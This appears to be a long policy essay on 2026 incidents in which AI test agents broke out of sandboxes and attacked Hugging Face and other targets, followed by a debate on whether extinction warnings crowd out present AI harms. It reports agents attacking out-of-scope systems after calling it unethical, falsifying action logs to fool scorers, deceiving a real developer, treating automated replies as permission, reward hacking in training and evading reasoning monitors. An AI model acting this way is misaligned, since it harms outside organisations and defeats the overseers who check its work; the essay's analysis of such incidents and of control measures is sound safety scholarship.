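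Other security specialists share some of the safety researchers' alarm. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that the break-in had not surprised him much, but that it was alarming because it was predictable. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, James Mickens blamed both the technology and the way companies govern it. He said that even the leading laboratories cannot guarantee that a model will behave as intended in every situation.

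Mickens also described a "healthy minority" of security researchers who are skeptical of the companies' accounts. Some suspect that there were earlier escapes, and that the companies disclosed these ones to prepare the public for a claim to have built AGI. AISI's incident makes it harder to dismiss the affair as advertising, since a government body found similar behaviour in both companies' models. The incident does not show whether the companies have disclosed every case.

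### What stronger safeguards would have changed

The best evidence for the security specialists' explanation comes from OpenAI. The company used software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans on many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

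That claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI evaluated the system after it knew what had happened. Someone also has to act on an alert, and the one on 27 June did not stop the run. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the June failure more directly than better detection would.

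OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. As a rough illustration, if the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. They would have been much less able to divide up the work, but they might still have done some damage, because a single agent found the first working login details.

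This result gives some support to each side. As EFF would say, the company had an easy precaution and did not use it. But part of that precaution is written instructions, which influence what a model tries to do but do not block its actions. The improvement therefore also shows how readily the model attacked infrastructure when those instructions were missing.

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, which complicates the case for better isolation. A stricter design might still have stopped them, and OpenAI is now separating risky work more thoroughly from the internet and its other systems. But Mickens, whose research group published a 2025 paper on new hardware and software to make such escapes harder, evidently thinks existing methods need improvement. He recalls people telling him at the time that he was guarding against science fiction.

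Narayanan and Kapoor, who published their revised views in Normal Tech in September, contrast alignment with **AI control**, which covers measures outside the model, such as sandboxes, monitors and limits on permissions. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that an extra dollar spent on control will probably achieve more than one spent on alignment. They think the safety community has put most of its effort into alignment, while the security community has wrongly regarded control as largely solved.

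The July remedies may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade the company's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the models to evade the monitors, so it does not show that Astra does so without being told to. But a monitor that would have caught the July agents may miss a later model that has some other reason to hide its plans.

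### What the agents' conduct adds

When an ordinary program damages another company's servers, it has usually followed faulty instructions. Many of the July agents, by contrast, recorded in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and then joined it. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Some others refused, including one that noted that people were gaining access to Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and stayed out. So the models' training had given them some relevant limits, but in most cases those limits did not stop them from joining the attack.

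OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. During one of the runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded them for it. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. A better sandbox would have kept the damage inside OpenAI, but it would not have corrected the training, and the company could have gone on rewarding the model for cheating.

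Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting login details and access that might help the group. Safety researchers have long worried that an AI system could seek resources and access because these are useful for almost any goal. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

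There is less evidence of hostility towards people. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their actions, and did so in about 7% of the transcripts he and his colleagues examined, but they were trying to fool the scorer. The false entries could still have misled an investigator who relied on those transcripts.

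The AISI agents went further in this respect, because at least one tried to deceive a real developer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that the person was real.

AISI's instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI explains that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically forbid deceiving people. A human tester with the same brief would still have known not to invent people and use them against a stranger. In some runs, AISI had also mistakenly made the task look impossible, which probably encouraged the agents to look for other routes. But some agents behaved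 this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Comparing models under the same conditions

The effects of a poorly secured sandbox and of a model's bad conduct are hard to separate in a single incident, because both were present. A better method is to test different models in the same sandbox. If one model attacks much more often than another, the sandbox does not explain the difference.

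AISI's incident allows a rough comparison of this kind. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. However, the runs were not independent, because agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. One agent's bad idea could raise its model's total. The comparison would also be unfair if the faulty prompts had gone to one model more often than another.

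AISI later simulated this type of attack to compare three OpenAI models safely. The models' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests, were off. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, Help Net Security reports.

Containment cannot explain that gap, but the design does not rule out other explanations. The percentage of completed attacks is the share of runs in which the model tries to attack, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. The invented figures below show two quite different ways to arrive at AISI's results.

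| Explanation | Astra tries | Astra's attempts succeed | Sol tries | Sol's attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally willing, Astra more skilled | 40% | 73% | 40% | about 16% |
| Equally skilled, Astra more willing | 36.5% | 80% | 7.9% | 80% |

Astra is certainly more skilled than Sol at some kinds of hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which models had to take over a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the starting position easier than AISI intended, so the result is weak evidence of how real companies would fare. It does show a large gap in skill between the two models, but breaking into a network requires different abilities from persuading a reviewer to accept bad code.

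Earlier tests also suggest that willingness to break rules was not rising steadily. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempted cheating at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol and GPT-5.5 tried to cheat about equally often, yet only Sol completed supply-chain attacks in the simulation. This fits the first row of the table better than the second, though taking a shortcut in a puzzle is a much smaller step than deceiving a developer.

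However, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activities, including creating fake identities and posting comments against accurate security reviews, at a higher rate than the older models. Such activities can happen even in attacks that fail, so the higher rate suggests some difference in what Astra would try.

The conditions also became unequal during the runs. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received this apparent encouragement. A person supervising a real test would presumably have refused, and Astra might then have stopped.

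According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI had given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made ordinary methods look hopeless. In some runs, Astra's output justified the attack as harmless or not prohibited. AISI therefore rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions were not the whole explanation.

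AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that recognises a simulation may attack because it treats the attack as harmless, which would exaggerate the danger. It may also behave well because it treats the simulation as a test, which would hide the danger. If Astra recognises simulations more often than Sol does, that could explain part of the gap between them.

OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI is assessing its own product, but its report need not contradict AISI, because Astra could break fewer rules in total and still complete more of the serious attacks it begins. A company might reasonably call such a model better aligned, but that would matter little to an outsider whose software the model had sabotaged.

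AISI could settle more of this by repeating the experiment, counting attempts separately from successes and having a person refuse every request for permission. If Astra stopped when refused, companies would have good reason to build such requests into their systems. If it carried on, greater skill would no longer be enough to explain its behavior, because the model would have ignored a direct order.

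### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its simulation, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release, planned for October, of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico linked the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

If OpenAI had thought its problem was only a weak test environment, it could have repaired the environment and released the model. Isolation is also less useful after a release, because customers want agents that can use their email, files and servers. Part of what they are buying is an agent that stays within the scope of its task. Someone who lets an agent update a company's website must either rely on it to leave the payroll alone or restrict its permissions very carefully.

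OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is stronger evidence of what the company believed than a warning in a blog post, because holding back a model costs money. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to avoid another incident. Several states were investigating the company, and Albanese had confirmed the Medicare breach the week before. The decision also doesn't show that the problem is permanent. By December, AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but that test measured its hacking ability, not whether it respected limits.

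### Why both explanations can be right

An agent harms an outsider only if it attempts something harmful and the safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose one run in 100 includes a harmful attempt, and safeguards stop 99 attempts out of 100. A company would then expect one harmful run in 10,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments. At those rates, it could expect three harmful runs in 30,000. Making either harmful attempts or safeguard failures ten times rarer would reduce the expected number to 0.3.

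EFF can therefore be right that better safeguards would have prevented the harm, and safety researchers can also be right that the attempts are a warning. They disagree about what happens next. In the calculation, the two probabilities are independent, but a more capable agent may be better at both planning attacks and defeating safeguards. The July agents also shared what they learned, so one agent's success made the next attempt easier. The incidents of 2026 may look like early accidents in a new industry if companies strengthen their safeguards as fast as their models improve, but otherwise the same failure could do far more damage.

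These incidents do not meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s narrow definition of loss of control, because people stopped the agents and regained control. Several of them do meet broader definitions. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models are reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control".

### What each explanation implies for law

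If missing safeguards are the main problem, the law should impose duties on whoever runs the agents, such as isolating dangerous tests, watching them in real time and naming someone with the authority to stop them. An inspector can check these without knowing why a model misbehaves. The duties would have to cover outside testers and government bodies as well as AI companies, since Anthropic's incident involved an outside firm's test environment and AISI is part of the British government.

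The rules would also have to apply before a model is released to the public. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a law that regulated only public releases would not have covered that model.

If the agents' conduct is the main problem, the law has to deal with the model too. A company might have to show that an agent stays within its instructions before giving it internet access, and to suspend training that rewards dangerous cheating. These duties are harder to enforce because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI says testers must also spot kinds of failure that earlier models never showed, and calls this an "urgent and open technical question". Lisa Thee of the Global Council for Responsible AI argues in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) that cybersecurity offers a way to make limits enforceable, by defining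 them, testing them and requiring proof of compliance. A rule that an agent must never act against a system outside its written scope would suit this method. Passing the test would be useful evidence, but it would not prove that the agent will always obey the rule.

Neither set of duties would stop criminals who use AI on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's safeguards have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. People who run those models may have neither OpenAI's monitoring software nor its security staff. Hugging Face would have needed good defences no matter who attacked it.

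Whichever explanation legislators prefer, they need better investigations. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They could not assess the safeguards or the planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although they say it removed nothing important without their noting it. Legislators therefore have independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what would have stopped them.

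The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants independent investigations to answer. They include whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's remedies would reliably address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation* wanted OpenAI to give a neutral body the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have, and suggested that the law should require companies to do this after incidents above a set level of severity. Fifteen state attorneys general had already written to OpenAI for more details in August, and Alabama's sent a subpoena. Those powers can produce documents about one company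 after an incident, but comparing training records and safeguards across several companies would require investigators with a standing right to see them.

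## Whether attention to long-term risk crowds out present harms

A committee that spends its autumn investigating rogue AI agents has less time for face recognition or unfair welfare algorithms. Since the letters and the *Nature* editorial of 2023, critics have argued that talk of extinction has this effect on a much larger scale, drawing attention, money and legislation away from people whom AI already harms. People who warn of extinction usually reply that governments can worry about both extinction and present harms. The critics' claim can be tested, but for a long time neither side offered much evidence.

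Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the claim into causal steps and question each one. In one version, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms by increasing hype and investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the worry too. They also doubt that more investment necessarily leads people to neglect present harms. Supporting any version of the claim requires evidence that work on present harms lost attention or resources and that the warnings caused the loss. The warnings could have reduced newspaper coverage of present harms without reducing research grants, so each needs its own test.

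### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology.

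Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

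Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The third used all three measures.

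The extinction headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. On a five-point scale, their rating of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who had read the extinction headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
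|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small *p* means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. Only the first row, which shows an increase in concern about immediate harms, has a value below 0.05.

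A critic could point to the sixth row as an exception. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true drop of 0.42 is unlikely, but a drop of 0.1 is possible.

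In every group of the third experiment, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of the two about equally. Headlines about extinction therefore did not come close to making the public more concerned about existential harms than immediate ones.

The experiments measured only the effect of reading five headlines once, while the critics object to years of repetition. In a real newspaper, an article about extinction may also replace one about a biased hiring tool that might have made readers worry about bias. The experiments could not detect that loss because the control group read nothing. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings as well, but their published conclusion is based on the ratings.

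When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes was more careful than her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments tested what readers feel, while the claim is also about what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

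A reader can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but a legislature has limited time for hearings. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings on AI a year, 15 of them on present harms. If warnings about extinction lead to seven hearings on that subject and the total rises to 27, present harms still get 15. If the total stays at 20 and the seven replace hearings on present harms, only eight of those remain, even if every voter is as worried about present harms as before.

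An experiment could test for crowding out more directly by having groups of participants read different news for several weeks and then divide $100 million among several AI harms. Legislators and their staff would be the most useful participants because they face that choice in their work.

### Concern and salience

Pollsters distinguish concern (how worried people say they are when asked) from salience (how important they find an issue compared with others). Americans report high concern about AI, but the salience of AI is low. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that only about half a percent of Gallup respondents name AI or advancing technology as the most important problem, and suspect that many of them are thinking of something ordinary, such as a data centre near their home.

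David Shor, a Democratic pollster, published figures in autumn 2026 that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. 80% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and 64% that it could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, although its salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

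These figures are consistent with Gallup's. If every voter considered AI the fifth most important issue, it would rank high on average, but nobody would name it first.

Because people paid little attention to AI to begin with, one worry about it is less likely to have displaced another. A sudden interest in extinction may instead have drawn attention away from crime or the cost of living. The weekly rise in Shor's figures suggests that total attention to AI grew, but the figures treat AI as a single issue, so they cannot show whether attention to bias and surveillance also grew. A repeated poll that listed several AI harms separately could show this.

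Warnings about extinction are also less effective than warnings about other harms at getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. A randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 had a similar result. Of the harms that 3,467 British adults read about, extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 on an index on which environmental damage scored 100 and job losses 58.

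Both results date from before September 2026, when an extinction warning reached a far larger audience than any campaign had managed.

### News coverage before and after Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, resigned from Anthropic. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that his announcement drew more than 170 million views and that CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. William Saunders had left OpenAI over similar fears by 2024, and Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic in February 2026, but neither departure drew nearly as much attention.

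Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the break-ins by AI agents that summer, which produced only a few headlines. In their view, a distorted media environment favours warnings of extinction over better-founded concerns. They estimate that the break-ins received "orders of magnitude" less attention, but they do not count articles, and the 170 million views measure only the reach of posts on one social network.

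Even if the difference was that large, the order of events counts against the claim of crowding out. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in almost eight weeks before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have pushed the story off the front pages in July and August. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute the thin coverage to the low salience of AI, the frequency of hacks and the absence of known harm to ordinary people. The contrast is evidence that editors and readers find extinction more gripping than a server breach, but to establish crowding out, one would also have to show that coverage of present harms fell after 8 September.

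In some respects Coxon's warning drew attention back to the break-ins. In his original posts, he called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. Ortutay (2026) started with the break-in when she compiled *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* for the Associated Press in late October.

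Concern about present harms and concern about long-term risk may have reinforced each other. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings failed to spread because conditions were not right, and that the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent success in mathematics changed those conditions. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* similarly describes Coxon as having set off a reaction to worrying developments that had already accumulated. On this account, a demonstrated harm made the forecast of long-term risk more believable, and the forecast then led more people to hear about the harm.

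Professional publicity may also have played a part. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relays a report by the technology publication Pirate Wires that a communications firm helped arrange Coxon's media appearances. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. Pirate Wires saw an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his posts. The firm's work may therefore explain the television interviews better than the spread of the posts. Its past clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who are on opposite sides of the argument about distraction.

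Article counts from calmer periods give little support to the idea that extinction dominates the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted AI coverage from 27 countries by type of risk. Societal risks accounted for 50.6% of the articles, existential risks for 7.24%, and environmental risks for only 1.86%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of every risk category except privacy and security varied across six countries, so an average can overstate or understate how much coverage a risk receives in a particular country.

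Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* and found more coverage of everyday uses and current effects than of speculative futures. But those articles appeared in the year before generative AI became popular, when few politicians were discussing extinction.

Such averages can also hide short bursts. If existential risk made up 7% of a year's articles but half of those appeared in two weeks, it could still have dominated the news while ministers were deciding what to do. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented that some outlets tend to put claims about extinction first. Her observation can be accurate even though the percentages are low, because it concerns the prominence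 of these claims rather than the volume of coverage.

Researchers could settle the question for 2026 by taking a fixed set of outlets, sorting every article on AI from June to December by the harm it discussed, and recording each article's length and position. Crowding out would mean that articles on bias, surveillance and security breaches became less frequent after 8 September, not merely that they made up a smaller share of a larger total.

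### Research on safety and ethics

Academics who study catastrophic risk and those who study unfair or abusive uses of AI mostly work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the selected papers by keyword and linked authors who had written papers together. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category.

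Roytburg and Miller also argue that the few connections between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. The shortage of short paths between the fields is better evidence of a divide. Shared papers connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5% under random labels.

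The divide is also less complete than the 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Shared keywords are weak evidence of a shared research programme, but these authors are at least familiar with some of the vocabulary of both fields.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. They used a language model to classify nearly all of them by how much each engaged with the other field. According to the model's classifications, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field, and 95.4% of all papers were disengaged from it.

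Only 163 papers did more than that. Of these, 72 discussed both sets of concerns but made few connections between them, 59 treated them as parts of a common problem, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach, for example by arguing that fear of future catastrophe obscures existing harm.

The classification is somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their scores showed only moderate agreement with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, but this procedure tends to raise agreement whether or not the model's scores are correct.

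Neither study shows that safety research has taken anything from ethics research, since researchers can ignore each other while both fields grow. At the conferences Roytburg and Miller examined, 2,959 papers used only ethics keywords and 2,874 used only safety keywords. These similar totals are evidence against the idea that ethics had been crowded out of academic publishing by 2025, though two of the three specialist conferences in the sample are ethics venues, which raises the ethics total.

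The lack of communication between the two fields may still do harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both were working on how to explain a model's decisions, on unreliable benchmarks and on weak governance, often without learning from each other. This duplicates effort, which is a different problem from one field distracting from the other, and more money for either would not fix it.

If crowding out were happening, doctoral students and established researchers would also move from ethics to safety, and funders would reject ethics proposals they would have accepted a few years earlier. Universities and grant-makers have records of both, including rejected applications, which don't appear in published papers.

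### Public money

Some private funding for work on present harms increased after the warnings of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. The August grants may have been under discussion before the public had heard much about extinction, so they are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in funding than against a slow decline.

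Government budgets are harder to interpret, because an increase in one does not prove a cut in another. Now that ministers have pledged Britain's AI Security Institute a large budget increase, critics can reasonably ask what the same government spends on investigating unfair automated decisions. But not all of the institute's money goes to long-term risk.

In the United States, CISA lost staff under an administration that was hostile to talk of AI safety, so extinction warnings are unlikely to have caused the losses. Anyone who blames such warnings for the weakness of an agency that deals with present harms would have to rule out other causes, such as austerity and hostility to regulation.

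A proper test would list what each government spent every year from 2020 on AI security, catastrophic risk, data protection and discrimination, and compare these sums with total spending on technology. Funding requests that finance ministries refused would be more revealing. If officials had refused a data-protection authority's request because the money was going to testing frontier models, that would be direct evidence of crowding out.

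### Bills, hearings and laws

Lawmakers kept proposing rules on present harms after extinction became a topic. In the six months after the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on liability for AI-generated content, privacy, workers' rights, labelling, election interference and deepfakes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. In 2025 California adopted both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots.

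Introducing a bill is easy, however, and most bills fail. It is also impossible to tell from the list how many more bills would have been introduced if nobody had mentioned extinction. The critics' strongest examples are the agenda of the Bletchley summit and the EU's code of practice, both of which gave rights less weight than catastrophic risks. Even in those cases, the harm to rights depends on how well other institutions and laws protect them.

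The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a rights bill that EFF supports, had stalled before Coxon's warning. It was still not law three months before he resigned.

His resignation changed how some members of Congress spent their time. Mowshowitz quotes an account by Nate Soares, who had arranged to meet one representative but saw about six come through the room with urgent questions. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI that lasted about two and a half hours. Its witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and of Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models. Members could have spent these hours on other issues, but nobody has shown that they would have spent them on surveillance or discrimination.

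The new interest had little time to displace other laws. The House had just begun a seven-week recess when *Understanding AI* reported on the resignation, and its writer thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the new year.

Researchers could test the claim by counting bills, hours of hearings and enacted laws by type of harm in Congress, the state legislatures and other parliaments. They would compare the periods before and after May 2023 and September 2026, and allow for the general growth of interest in AI. The critics would have a strong case if attention to present harms fell in absolute terms while attention to catastrophic risks rose, and if this shift was sharpest among legislators who had taken up the warnings.

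The count would need a rule for classifying the agent break-ins. The Senate hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", and one senator displayed a slide about Hugging Face. The hearing would count as attention to long-term risk if it were classified under loss of control, but as attention to the demonstrated harms that EFF wants lawmakers to address if it were classified under security breaches.

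## Measures that serve both aims and measures that set them against each other

The escaped agents can be classed as a security breach or as an early loss of control. The choice matters less for drafting a law than for classifying hearings, because a duty to isolate dangerous tests works the same way under either description. Other measures help one cause at the expense of another. The table compares eight measures, and the last three cause most of the conflict. In the table, "weights" means a model's trained parameters.

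| Measure | Cybersecurity | Digital rights | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating and monitoring systems under test | Keeps test agents out of other people's networks | Protects personal data on those networks | Contains misaligned agents unless they defeat the controls |
| Protecting model weights | Keeps capable hacking tools from thieves | Little direct effect | Stops thieves from running a dangerous model without safeguards |
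| Incident reporting | Tells victims and other companies what to fix | Lets people learn that an intruder saw their data | Gives early evidence of dangerous behaviour |
| Independent audits | Check a company's defences | Cover users' data, but not what customers do with a model | Check safety claims, including for unreleased models |
| Legal protection for security researchers | Encourages more people to look for flaws | Helps researchers expose leaks and bias | Lets outsiders test safeguards on models they can reach |
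| Publishing weights | Helps defenders and attackers | Allows private use without permission, and abuse nobody can stop | Rules out recalling a dangerous model |
| Refusing security requests | Hinders attackers and some defenders | Needs no identity check, but blocks lawful research | Makes misuse of hosted models harder |
| Restricting access and monitoring users | Gives selected defenders a head start | Costs privacy and anonymity | Limits misuse and lets a company withdraw a model |

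### Measures with wide support

Isolation limits what a system under test can reach, and monitoring alerts staff if it gets further. OpenAI intended its test agents to connect to the outside only through a program that fetched software packages for them. OpenAI (2026) says the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that program, then moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access. A sandbox's security therefore depends on the software connected to it. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, accepting that research would be slower. This kind of monitoring has little effect on the public's privacy because the company is watching its own tests.

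Companies can protect weights by encrypting them, limiting which staff can copy them and restricting how much data can leave the machines that store them. A model with 320 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 320 gigabytes. If only one gigabyte a day can leave those machines, a thief would need more than ten months to copy the model over the network. The protection loses most of its value once someone publishes an equally capable model.

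One company's incident report can lead others to find problems of their own. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, McKerchar writes in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. The review found intrusions into three organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in July. Two of the three had not noticed them, PBS reports, so they could hardly have fixed the weakness or warned anyone affected.

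A company can report only what it finds, and a detailed report may help attackers if it appears before the victims have fixed the flaw. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that CISA design a national system for tracking breaches and that a new federally funded research centre later take over routine data collection.

Audits go beyond reporting because outsiders check what a company says about itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors have access to confidential information and examine four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top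 two levels are not yet feasible. Findings can also become misleading within days as companies change their systems. An audit of a model's developer would not reveal that a welfare office uses a sound model unfairly.

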